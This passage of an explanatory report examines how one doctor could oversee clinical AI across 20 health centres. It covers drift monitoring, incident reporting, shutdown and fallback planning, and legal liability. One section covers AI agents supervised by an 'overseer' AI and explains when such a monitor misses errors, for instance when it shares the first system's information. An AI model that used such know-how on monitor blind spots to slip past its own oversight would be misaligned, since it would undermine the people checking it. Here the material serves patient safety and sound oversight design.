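All of these methods need a doctor to judge cases. Software can check every case for changes in the data without a doctor, but this does not show whether the AI is correct. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates the two tasks, with one statistical test for changes in patients' characteristics since the AI's launch and another for a loss of accuracy. The second test requires knowing the right answers.

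Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026) simulated this kind of monitoring for two commercial chest X-ray programs at two NHS trusts. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures, which would also suit health centres with different owners. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

To monitor inputs, the software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged images that were unlike the rest. It flagged 78 of 898 images, and about 90 per cent of those flagged had quality problems, mostly poor positioning of the patient. A health centre could use the same idea to find a dirty lens. It could also track how often staff leave out the temperature, or how many words the speech software transcribes with low confidence.

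Luis and colleagues monitored outputs with a CUSUM chart for each finding the programs could report, such as an enlarged aorta. They used the patient's age and sex to estimate how often the AI should report the finding, and the chart raised an alarm if the odds seemed to have doubled or halved. One program set off alarms for three findings and the other for one. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for that. An output chart also cannot distinguish a broken AI from an influenza season. Comparing neighbouring centres helps, since influenza would raise the numbers at all of them.

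The study also tracked how often eight human readers, four at each trust, accepted the AI's reports over ten sessions. The rate stayed flat at one trust and, on the fitted trend, rose from about 71 to 83 per cent at the other. Those readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. The study had no correct answers for comparison, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Utah's agreement rates have the same weakness.

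The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost the input and output data from one trust before they could analyse them. A network would have to keep such data for years to detect slow drift.

### Drift and site differences in working systems

The best study of a new deployment is *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Google's mammography AI ran silently at 12 NHS screening sites in London, so its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier. At one of the two screening services, the AI flagged 11.3 per cent of women for recall, while the first human reader flagged 3.8 per cent. At the other, the figures were 12.3 and 5.3 per cent.

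The researchers found this after about two weeks, because they had scheduled a review. They raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The second rate was still more than five percentage points above the human reader's, although the target was a gap of at most two. The AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, so the problem was mainly the choice of threshold.

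Equipment was one likely cause. In the same team's study of older records, the AI recalled 10.9 per cent of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of machine and 6.3 per cent of those whose mammograms came from an older model by the same manufacturer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of mammograms flagged by an AI by nearly a third. Twenty health centres with donated X-ray machines and assorted phones would probably differ from one another even more than the hospitals whose sepsis alerts needed different cut-offs.

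The largest study of slow drift comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared scores from 2016 with those from 2020. Among patients in the top tenth of risk, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, and false positives rose by about 18,300. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

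Most of that fall came from a drop in the proportion of veterans who were admitted or died, from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, rather than from the algorithm. On the published figures, this drop alone would have lowered the share to about 14.9 per cent. The researchers began their analysis in January 2023, nearly two years after the study's last patient outcomes in March 2021, and could do it only because the health service holds its patients' records in one place.

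AI models do not always get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites tests in several fields in which performance declined for 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but it warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The most reliable check is to compare the AI's advice with what happened to the patient. Kelly and colleagues needed up to 39 months of follow-up to know which women had cancer, so during the live test they had to use recall rates instead. At a health centre, the outcome may be clear within days, but staff often don't hear about it. A man whom the AI wrongly reassured may go to a hospital in another district, buy medicine from a shop, recover on his own or die at home, and the centre's records won't show it.

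The AI in the earlier examples misses about four seriously ill patients a week across the network. If follow-up reaches 39 per cent of them, as Penda's phone calls did, the service hears of one missed patient per centre about every 13 weeks. If a fault doubled the misses at one centre, the service would hear of two in 13 weeks, which could easily be chance. The people who do not answer the phone may also include the sickest. Community health workers who visit homes, as India's ASHAs do, could find out more than a phone call would.

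Automation can also remove a check that hospitals rely on. If AI reports normal chest X-rays alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images the AI called normal. In the example network, the doctor's audit of cases that the AI did not escalate serves the same purpose.

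### Nurses, complaints and incident reports

Because a nurse sees patients when they come back, she may be the first to notice that the tablet keeps missing dehydration in babies, or that it misunderstands older people from one valley. But staff may also assume that the AI is already dealing with a problem. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer sees bleeding on a child's brain scan but does not report it, expecting the triage software to move the scan up the list. The software was not designed for children, and the scan waits for hours.

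Giving every nurse a button marked "this looks wrong" and counting the presses by centre would help. The counts should go to someone who sees all 20 centres, because during a shared failure each nurse may think the problem is only at her own centre.

Patients' complaints are a weaker signal. Someone who receives wrong advice and recovers has no reason to complain, and someone who gets worse may blame the illness. A sudden cluster of complaints from one centre is still worth investigating.

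Formal incident reports are also incomplete. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, in which 16 per cent described actual harm and only 4 per cent near misses. Near misses are normally more common than injuries, so staff probably left most of them unreported. The reports also don't include the number of patients who used the device, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

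If an incident report does not say which software version was running, nobody can connect the incident with an update. In another study they cite, 44.9 per cent of radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received version updates. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that departments list the current version of every AI device and ask suppliers whether they collect incident reports from all their sites.

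### An AI that monitors the AI

One doctor cannot watch 800 consultations, but another AI might be able to. ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research, has begun a four-year, $62.7 million programme to build AI agents for people with heart failure. The agents are meant to adjust medicines, appointments, diet and exercise between visits, partly without a clinician. *ADVOCATE*, the programme's page, says there is no clear way yet to ensure that such agents work safely at scale, so the programme is also funding a supervisory AI, or "overseer".

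A Stanford University team will build the overseer, which will work in three stages. The first picks out unusual cases, the second applies fixed rules, and in the third an auditing agent examines claims in depth and gives its reasons for each. Every stage uses more computing than the one before. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. No results appear to be available yet.

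Cheuy, Na and colleagues, also at Stanford, describe a narrower example from radiology, in which a group of models checks in real time the output of an AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. Checking one defined finding on a scan is much easier than checking a whole consultation.

A monitor, such as a second triage AI, helps less if it shares the first AI's mistakes. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the errors it has enough information to detect. If the record always contains that information, 10 per cent of errors get through. If half the errors come from something missing or false in the record, such as a mistranslated symptom, the monitor misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 55 per cent get through. An outlier filter might flag a strange-looking transcript, but it would miss a fluent one with the same error.

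A monitor therefore gains more from having its own information, such as the original recording or a second blood pressure reading, than from being a different model. Updoc, one of the companies building the heart-failure agents, plans to check every proposed action against rules written by clinicians. These rules don't share a language model's reasoning errors, but they still depend on what the patient told the model.

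Faulty updates are easier to guard against than missing information. Every night, the service could run 500 stored cases with known answers through the live system and compare the results with the previous night's. This would expose many faulty updates before the centres opened, but it would not detect a dirty lens, because the stored cases do not change. The service could also install each update at two centres first and move the whole daily audit there. In the earlier example, the alarm would then come after about seven patients, instead of 74, had received wrong advice.

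### Stopping safely

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures can spread rapidly and silently without monitoring, and that monitoring is insufficient without a fallback. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) likewise ties monitoring to decisions about which systems to update. Alarms are of little use to patients unless someone has the authority to act on them.

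The network needs to decide in advance who can stop the AI and at which centres. A nurse should be able to stop it at her own centre without asking, because the connection to the doctor may be down. The doctor should be able to stop it at any or all centres. When no doctor is on duty, a fixed rule should determine when it is stopped. Restarting the AI should be harder than stopping it, and the supplier, which loses money while the system is off, should not decide alone to restart it.

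Stopping the AI on every alarm would be a mistake, because the separate charts give one false alarm per 25 working days and the network would lose its AI needlessly about ten times a year. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping, a plan for returning to the previous version and, where needed, a new test before reactivation. A warning might lead the doctor to read a day's cases, and a grave error at two centres might stop the system.

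The remedy also depends on the fault. Going back to the previous version fixes a bad update, but not a worn-out X-ray machine. It wouldn't have helped the breast-screening site either, because the AI there had not changed. Sometimes the service can stop part of the system and keep the rest running. In the case of the child's brain scan, the hospital kept the AI for adults and moved every child's scan to the top of the radiologist's list.

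The hardest part is caring for patients after the AI is stopped. If it is stopped at one centre and the doctor gives each of the 40 patients there five minutes by phone, that takes 200 minutes. Escalated cases from the 19 working centres take another 190, which leaves 90 minutes for an audit that normally takes 200. With two centres without AI, the doctor has 580 minutes of work before auditing anything. With all 20 without it, the doctor could speak to 96 of the 800 patients in a day.

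The other 704 would depend on the nurses, who would need paper triage rules and recent practice in working alone, as well as the standing permission they already need for emergencies. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call for studies of planned downtime because the effects of withdrawing AI remain poorly measured. A network could run such a study by having each centre work without the AI for a day every few months, with a second doctor on call.

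Some centres might fail that test, especially those staffed only by community health workers. The doctor would then hesitate to switch off the AI even when it was making mistakes, because the patients would have nobody else. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) calls for a plan to remove a failing system safely from a service. If no one can monitor a system that changes over time, it suggests licensing it only for a short period, after which it must pass its tests again. For a centre with no fallback, the plan would have to include a visiting nurse or transport to the next centre, which the service would need to pay for before introducing the AI.

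## Accountability and legal liability

Suppose the man with the three-week cough visits one of the 20 centres while the network still uses prior approval. The nurse notes that he has lost weight and sweats at night. The AI recommends treatment for bronchitis, and the doctor, who has 800 cases to review that day, approves it after 36 seconds. Ten weeks later a hospital diagnoses tuberculosis. By then one of his lungs is permanently damaged, and his daughter has caught the disease.

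A harmed patient's family may want somebody to explain what happened and answer their questions, which is a matter of accountability. They may also want to know who deserves blame, which is a matter of moral responsibility. If the patient can no longer work, they will need money, and liability determines whether anyone has to pay it.

Accountability and legal liability don't always fall on the same person. If a doctor approves 800 AI recommendations without reading them and all 800 turn out to be sound, the doctor deserves blame but owes no compensation, because nobody was harmed. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in hospitals, people often confuse legal liability with clinicians' duties, hospitals' duties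 and vendors' obligations, and all four remain poorly defined.

### Blame without control

The doctor's best moral defence is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for something they could neither know nor control. The doctor did not have time to read the nurse's notes in 36 seconds, and the network's operator had set the number of patients.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which deals with military robots, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for control. The person may be able to press a button but lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They may also lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or misjudge what the system can do, as with automation bias.

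The two philosophers set two conditions for meaningful control. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the relevant facts and reasons, so that it would act differently if they were different. They describe software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. The doctor's approval has the same fault if the doctor would have approved the bronchitis treatment whatever the nurse had written. A service could measure this by planting errors and checking how often doctors catch them. The second condition, "tracing", requires that the outcome can be followed back to at least one person who designed or operated the system and can properly answer for it.

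Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest an automated system tends to absorb the blame for failures they had limited control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also left a troublesome filter in service. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed human error.

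Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the woman, and the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. But investigators suspected the driver had been watching a video, so a person in a moral crumple zone may deserve part of the blame.

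The supervising clinician could easily end up in the same position. The doctor's name is on the approval, but the man's record doesn't name the people who chose the software and set the caseload. Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, but she expects perceptions of fault to influence official findings. Patients may also look to the doctor first. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study agreed that they remain responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the tools work.

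### Accepting the post

The reply to this defence is that the doctor took the job and knew, or should have known, that dividing 480 minutes among 800 patients would leave an average of 36 seconds for each. Philosophers often make the point with a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot who cannot avoid a collision because of how the aircraft's systems work. The pilot may still be responsible if he could have checked those systems beforehand and didn't.

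The comparison with a drunk driver is imperfect because a driver who stays at home harms nobody, while a doctor who turns down the post may leave 20 centres without any doctor. The operator also chose the doctor's caseload and could have changed it, whereas nobody else planned what the driver did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and that responsibility can pass to them if they failed in their duties.

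The doctor's responsibility depends on what happened before the 36-second reviews began. If the operator hired the doctor to review 100 cases a day and raised the number to 800 that morning, the doctor could reasonably claim to have had little control. That claim gets weaker with every week the doctor keeps signing without objecting. If the doctor knew the caseload from the start, the doctor is responsible for accepting it and for giving approvals that led nurses and patients to believe someone had checked, which would wrong all 800 patients, including those who recovered.

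The doctor is less to blame for missing the weight loss itself than a doctor with ten minutes for the case would be. But the weight loss was in the notes, where a quick reader might have spotted it. If the nurse and the AI had never asked about it, even a careful reviewer could have missed the diagnosis.

On these facts, I think the operator deserves more blame than the doctor, because it knew the same figures and had the power to change them. It could have hired more doctors, or used review by exception and told patients that no doctor would see most cases. The doctor had fewer options, such as objecting in writing, or reviewing 96 cases properly and leaving the rest unsigned.

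### One patient and four possible defendants

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who claims malpractice generally has to prove that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the patient's injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

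The man could probably establish that the supervising doctor owed him a duty of care, because the doctor authorised his treatment. To prove a breach, his lawyer would argue that a competent doctor reads the nurse's notes before approving treatment, and the software's log would show how long the case was open. Lack of time may be a weak defence, because the English Court of Appeal held in *Wilsher v Essex* (1986) that the standard of care depends on the post and not on the experience of the person who fills it. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Beyond Automation* that courts should ask what could reasonably be demanded of the professional in the actual circumstances, and that a duty to supervise means little without the time, information and authority to do it. They add that poor working conditions don't automatically excuse the doctor.

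The man must also prove that the delay caused the damage. Suppose 10 per cent of patients like him have lasting lung damage if treatment starts at once, and 30 per cent if it starts ten weeks late. Of the 30 damaged patients in every 100 treated late, ten would have had the damage anyway:

chance that the delay caused the damage = (30 − 10) ÷ 30 = 67 per cent

Civil courts usually require a probability of more than 50 per cent that the delay caused the harm, so he would succeed. If the delay raised the risk only from 10 to 15 per cent, that probability would be 33 per cent and he would normally lose, although some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

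If the network had used review by exception and the AI had not escalated the case, the doctor would never have seen it. The man would then have trouble proving that this doctor owed him a duty of care, and he would instead bring his claim against whoever set the escalation rules.

The nurse has to meet the standard of a competent nurse, or of a competent community health worker if that is her role. She recorded the symptoms correctly and passed them on, which may well be enough to meet it. Many tuberculosis programmes tell staff to test anyone who has coughed for two weeks or more. If her centre had such a rule, she may have breached her duty by relying on the AI instead.

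The nurse's employer is normally liable for her negligence at work. The doctor is usually liable for it only after supervising her badly, for example by ignoring earlier mistakes. Courts once treated a surgeon as the "captain of the ship", answerable for everyone in the operating room, and *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* reports that surgeons still broadly see themselves this way. The captain-of-the-ship rule would be harsh for a doctor who did not choose or train the nurses at 20 centres and cannot watch them work. The ordinary rule that makes employers liable for their staff does not cover the AI's mistakes, because the AI is not an employee.

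The man can sue the clinic operator as the employer of the nurse or the doctor, but then he has to prove that one of them was negligent. The operator may also argue that the doctor is a contractor from a telehealth company. His stronger claim is that the operator was itself negligent. American courts have allowed such claims against hospitals since an Illinois case, *Darling v. Charleston*, in 1965. He would need to show that a careful operator would not have given one doctor 800 cases a day, or would have audited the AI, and that this would have led to an earlier diagnosis. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, lists institutional and procurement liability separately from the liability of clinicians and developers.

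The developer is the hardest to sue, at least in the United States. According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, developers can be liable for defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn users of a system's limits. But one wrong diagnosis does not prove a defect, because even a good AI makes mistakes. The man's lawyer would need evidence of a pattern, such as tests in which the AI ignored weight loss whenever a nurse typed it into the free-text notes. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law.

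The developer could invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts developed mainly for drugs and devices. It lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. Tambone and colleagues think the doctrine fits poorly when the doctor cannot realistically verify the system's output. It would fit especially badly if the developer had advertised its AI as a way for one doctor to run 20 centres, because the developer would have known to expect little checking.

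### What mock jurors decided

Few malpractice cases about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which American adults each read one of four versions of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and her physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version.

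Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts and have no lay juries in malpractice cases.

| Group | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
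| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave physicians the lowest ratings for rejecting standard advice. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The reason is unclear. It could be chance, different participants or a change in how people see AI.

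Radiology experiments found the same penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, in which participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing something on a scan if an AI had found it. The lead author, Michael Bernstein, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without AI. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame.

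*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same research group, describes a case in which an AI correctly flagged bleeding in the brain, the radiologist saw none, and the patient suffered brain damage after receiving a blood thinner. Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions, in which the radiologist looked at the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. When the radiologist looked once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist looked twice. The difference was 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33.

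These results could both help and hurt the doctor in the tuberculosis case. Bronchitis is an ordinary diagnosis for a cough, so jurors might sympathise with a doctor who followed the AI. But the jurors in these results also cared about how the radiologist reached the decision, and a log showing a 36-second review would look bad. Writing down a likely diagnosis before opening the AI's may reduce automation bias, and it might also protect the doctor in court.

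Doctors can protect themselves by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In a 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. This fear weakens supervision, because a supervising clinician's job is to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

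Jurors may also want to blame the AI, which cannot be a defendant. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the organisation that deployed the AI, its user and the AI. A third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers said that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, the AI's share often moved to the victim and the user. In the tuberculosis case, a juror might decide that the man should have mentioned his weight loss more forcefully. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half the fault receives no damages, so a small shift could cost him the whole award.

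In all these experiments, people read a short description of a case online, without hearing witnesses or discussing it with other jurors. None of the experiments involved a supervisor who had hundreds of cases a day or who never saw the patient's record.

### European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI, including diagnostic tools and triage algorithms, to count as high-risk. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to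 €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the money does not go to injured patients.

Neither article mentions time or limits the number of patients or centres per overseer. A regulator could still decide that a doctor with 36 seconds per case lacks the necessary support. The operator would then have to defend that figure.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage of patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, including medical devices. Most of the software in the example network would therefore have until August 2028, although an emergency triage system might have to comply eight months sooner.

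A patient's right to compensation will change earlier. EU countries must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will cover products put on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless.

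The directive also helps patients with evidence that they can rarely get themselves. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. Companies remain liable for defects introduced by their later updates. Under these rules, patients would have a much stronger case if a bad update harmed people at all 20 centres than if the AI gave one wrong answer.

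Each country's law still governs claims against the doctor, the nurse or the operator for poor care. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software needs its authorisation. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, and FDA guidance revised in January 2026 describes how the agency applies the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must give its recommendations to a healthcare professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

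The exemption would not cover much of the AI in a one-doctor network, such as X-ray readers, which analyse images, and chatbots that advise patients rather than professionals. A tool that only makes suggestions to the supervising doctor could qualify, but a doctor with 36 seconds could hardly review the basis for them. However, the exemption depends on how the developer intends the software to work, so an operator's later decision to triple the caseload might not affect it. The FDA can also leave a question to the states. It declined to comment on Doctronic's prescription renewal service in Utah, saying the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

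State medical boards license doctors and can discipline one who approves AI recommendations without reading them, whether or not a patient is harmed. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. That puts the burden on the doctor, whom the boards can discipline. The boards generally have no authority over the company that wrote the software, and Utah's board could not stop the Doctronic pilot.

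Neither the FDA nor the federation has limited how many patients or centres one supervisor of AI can cover, and state limits on supervising nurse practitioners do not apply to software. However, a 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all the records it creates. Read literally, this would rule out review by exception and limit a network to the number of patients whose records its doctors can read.

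### Indian rules

The Indian government's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of March 2020 set the strictest limits on AI. AI may help a registered doctor evaluate a patient, but it may not counsel patients or prescribe medicines. The doctor must deliver the advice or prescription and communicate directly with the patient.

The guidelines set no maximum number of patients either, but the doctor's duty to communicate with each patient limits the number in practice. At five minutes per patient, one doctor could speak to everyone from only two or three centres in the example network. Approving an AI's message without speaking to the patient would not be enough. A health worker can sit with the patient and help with the call. The limit does not apply to every visit, because some staff at government centres may treat minor illnesses themselves under their own rules. India would have to change the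 guidelines before one doctor could supervise AI that advises patients directly at 20 centres.

Under a 1995 Supreme Court ruling in India, patients harmed at a facility that is free for everyone generally cannot use the consumer courts, which are quicker and cheaper than the ordinary courts. This applies to most patients at government health centres.

### Who pays under Doctronic's terms

Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. On its own, this seems better for patients than the usual arrangement, in which insurance covers the doctor but not the software.

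Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its AI system, leaving it unclear who would be responsible for an error. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has criticised these terms. An insurer normally pays only what its customer legally owes, so if a patient has signed away the right to claim, Doctronic may owe nothing and its insurer may have nothing to pay.

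A court might refuse to enforce the disclaimer. In 1963 the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign before treatment, because medical care is a necessity and the patient had no real power to bargain. Utah's courts don't have to follow that decision. The service charges $4 per renewal, but a seriously injured patient would have to fund a lawsuit to find out whether the disclaimer is enforceable.

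### Developers who accept liability

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening software IDx-DR, accepts liability for the software's results when clinics use it as authorised, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do this. According to *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues think the developer should be at fault if a provider used the software properly and carefully, but the clinician should be at fault if the software only assisted.

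In a one-doctor network that uses prior approval, that line means a developer can say that its AI only assisted the doctor who signed. The doctor's 36-second review might then add little safety but move liability from the company to the doctor, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone. Under review by exception, the cases that no doctor sees look more like autonomous use, so the developer would have more reason to accept liability for them. A contract could avoid the problem by making the developer liable for any wrong recommendation that the doctor had not changed, even if the doctor approved it.

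Digital Diagnostics also took on a much narrower risk. Its software looks for one slowly developing disease in patients whom staff photograph in a standard way, and a trial had measured how often it was wrong. A developer whose AI handles anyone who walks into a health centre cannot predict its liability costs nearly as well. Many software contracts instead limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid, or make the customer cover claims against the supplier. Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals in 2024 to use their bargaining power to get better terms, but a small rural operator has less of that power.

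Invented figures can illustrate the possible cost of errors. The example network sees 176,000 patients in a year of 220 working days. If one recommendation in 1,000 is gravely wrong, that makes 176 grave errors a year. If one in ten of those leads to a claim of $100,000, the claims come to $1.76 million a year, or $10 per patient. If no contract assigns that cost, much of it falls on injured patients who never sue.

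An insurer asked to cover such a network would want to know how many cases the doctor reviews, how long each review takes and how often the AI is wrong. It could refuse cover above a certain caseload, or charge so much that the operator hires a second doctor. No law in the EU, the United States or India sets a maximum number of centres per supervising clinician, so the first such limit may well appear in an insurance policy.
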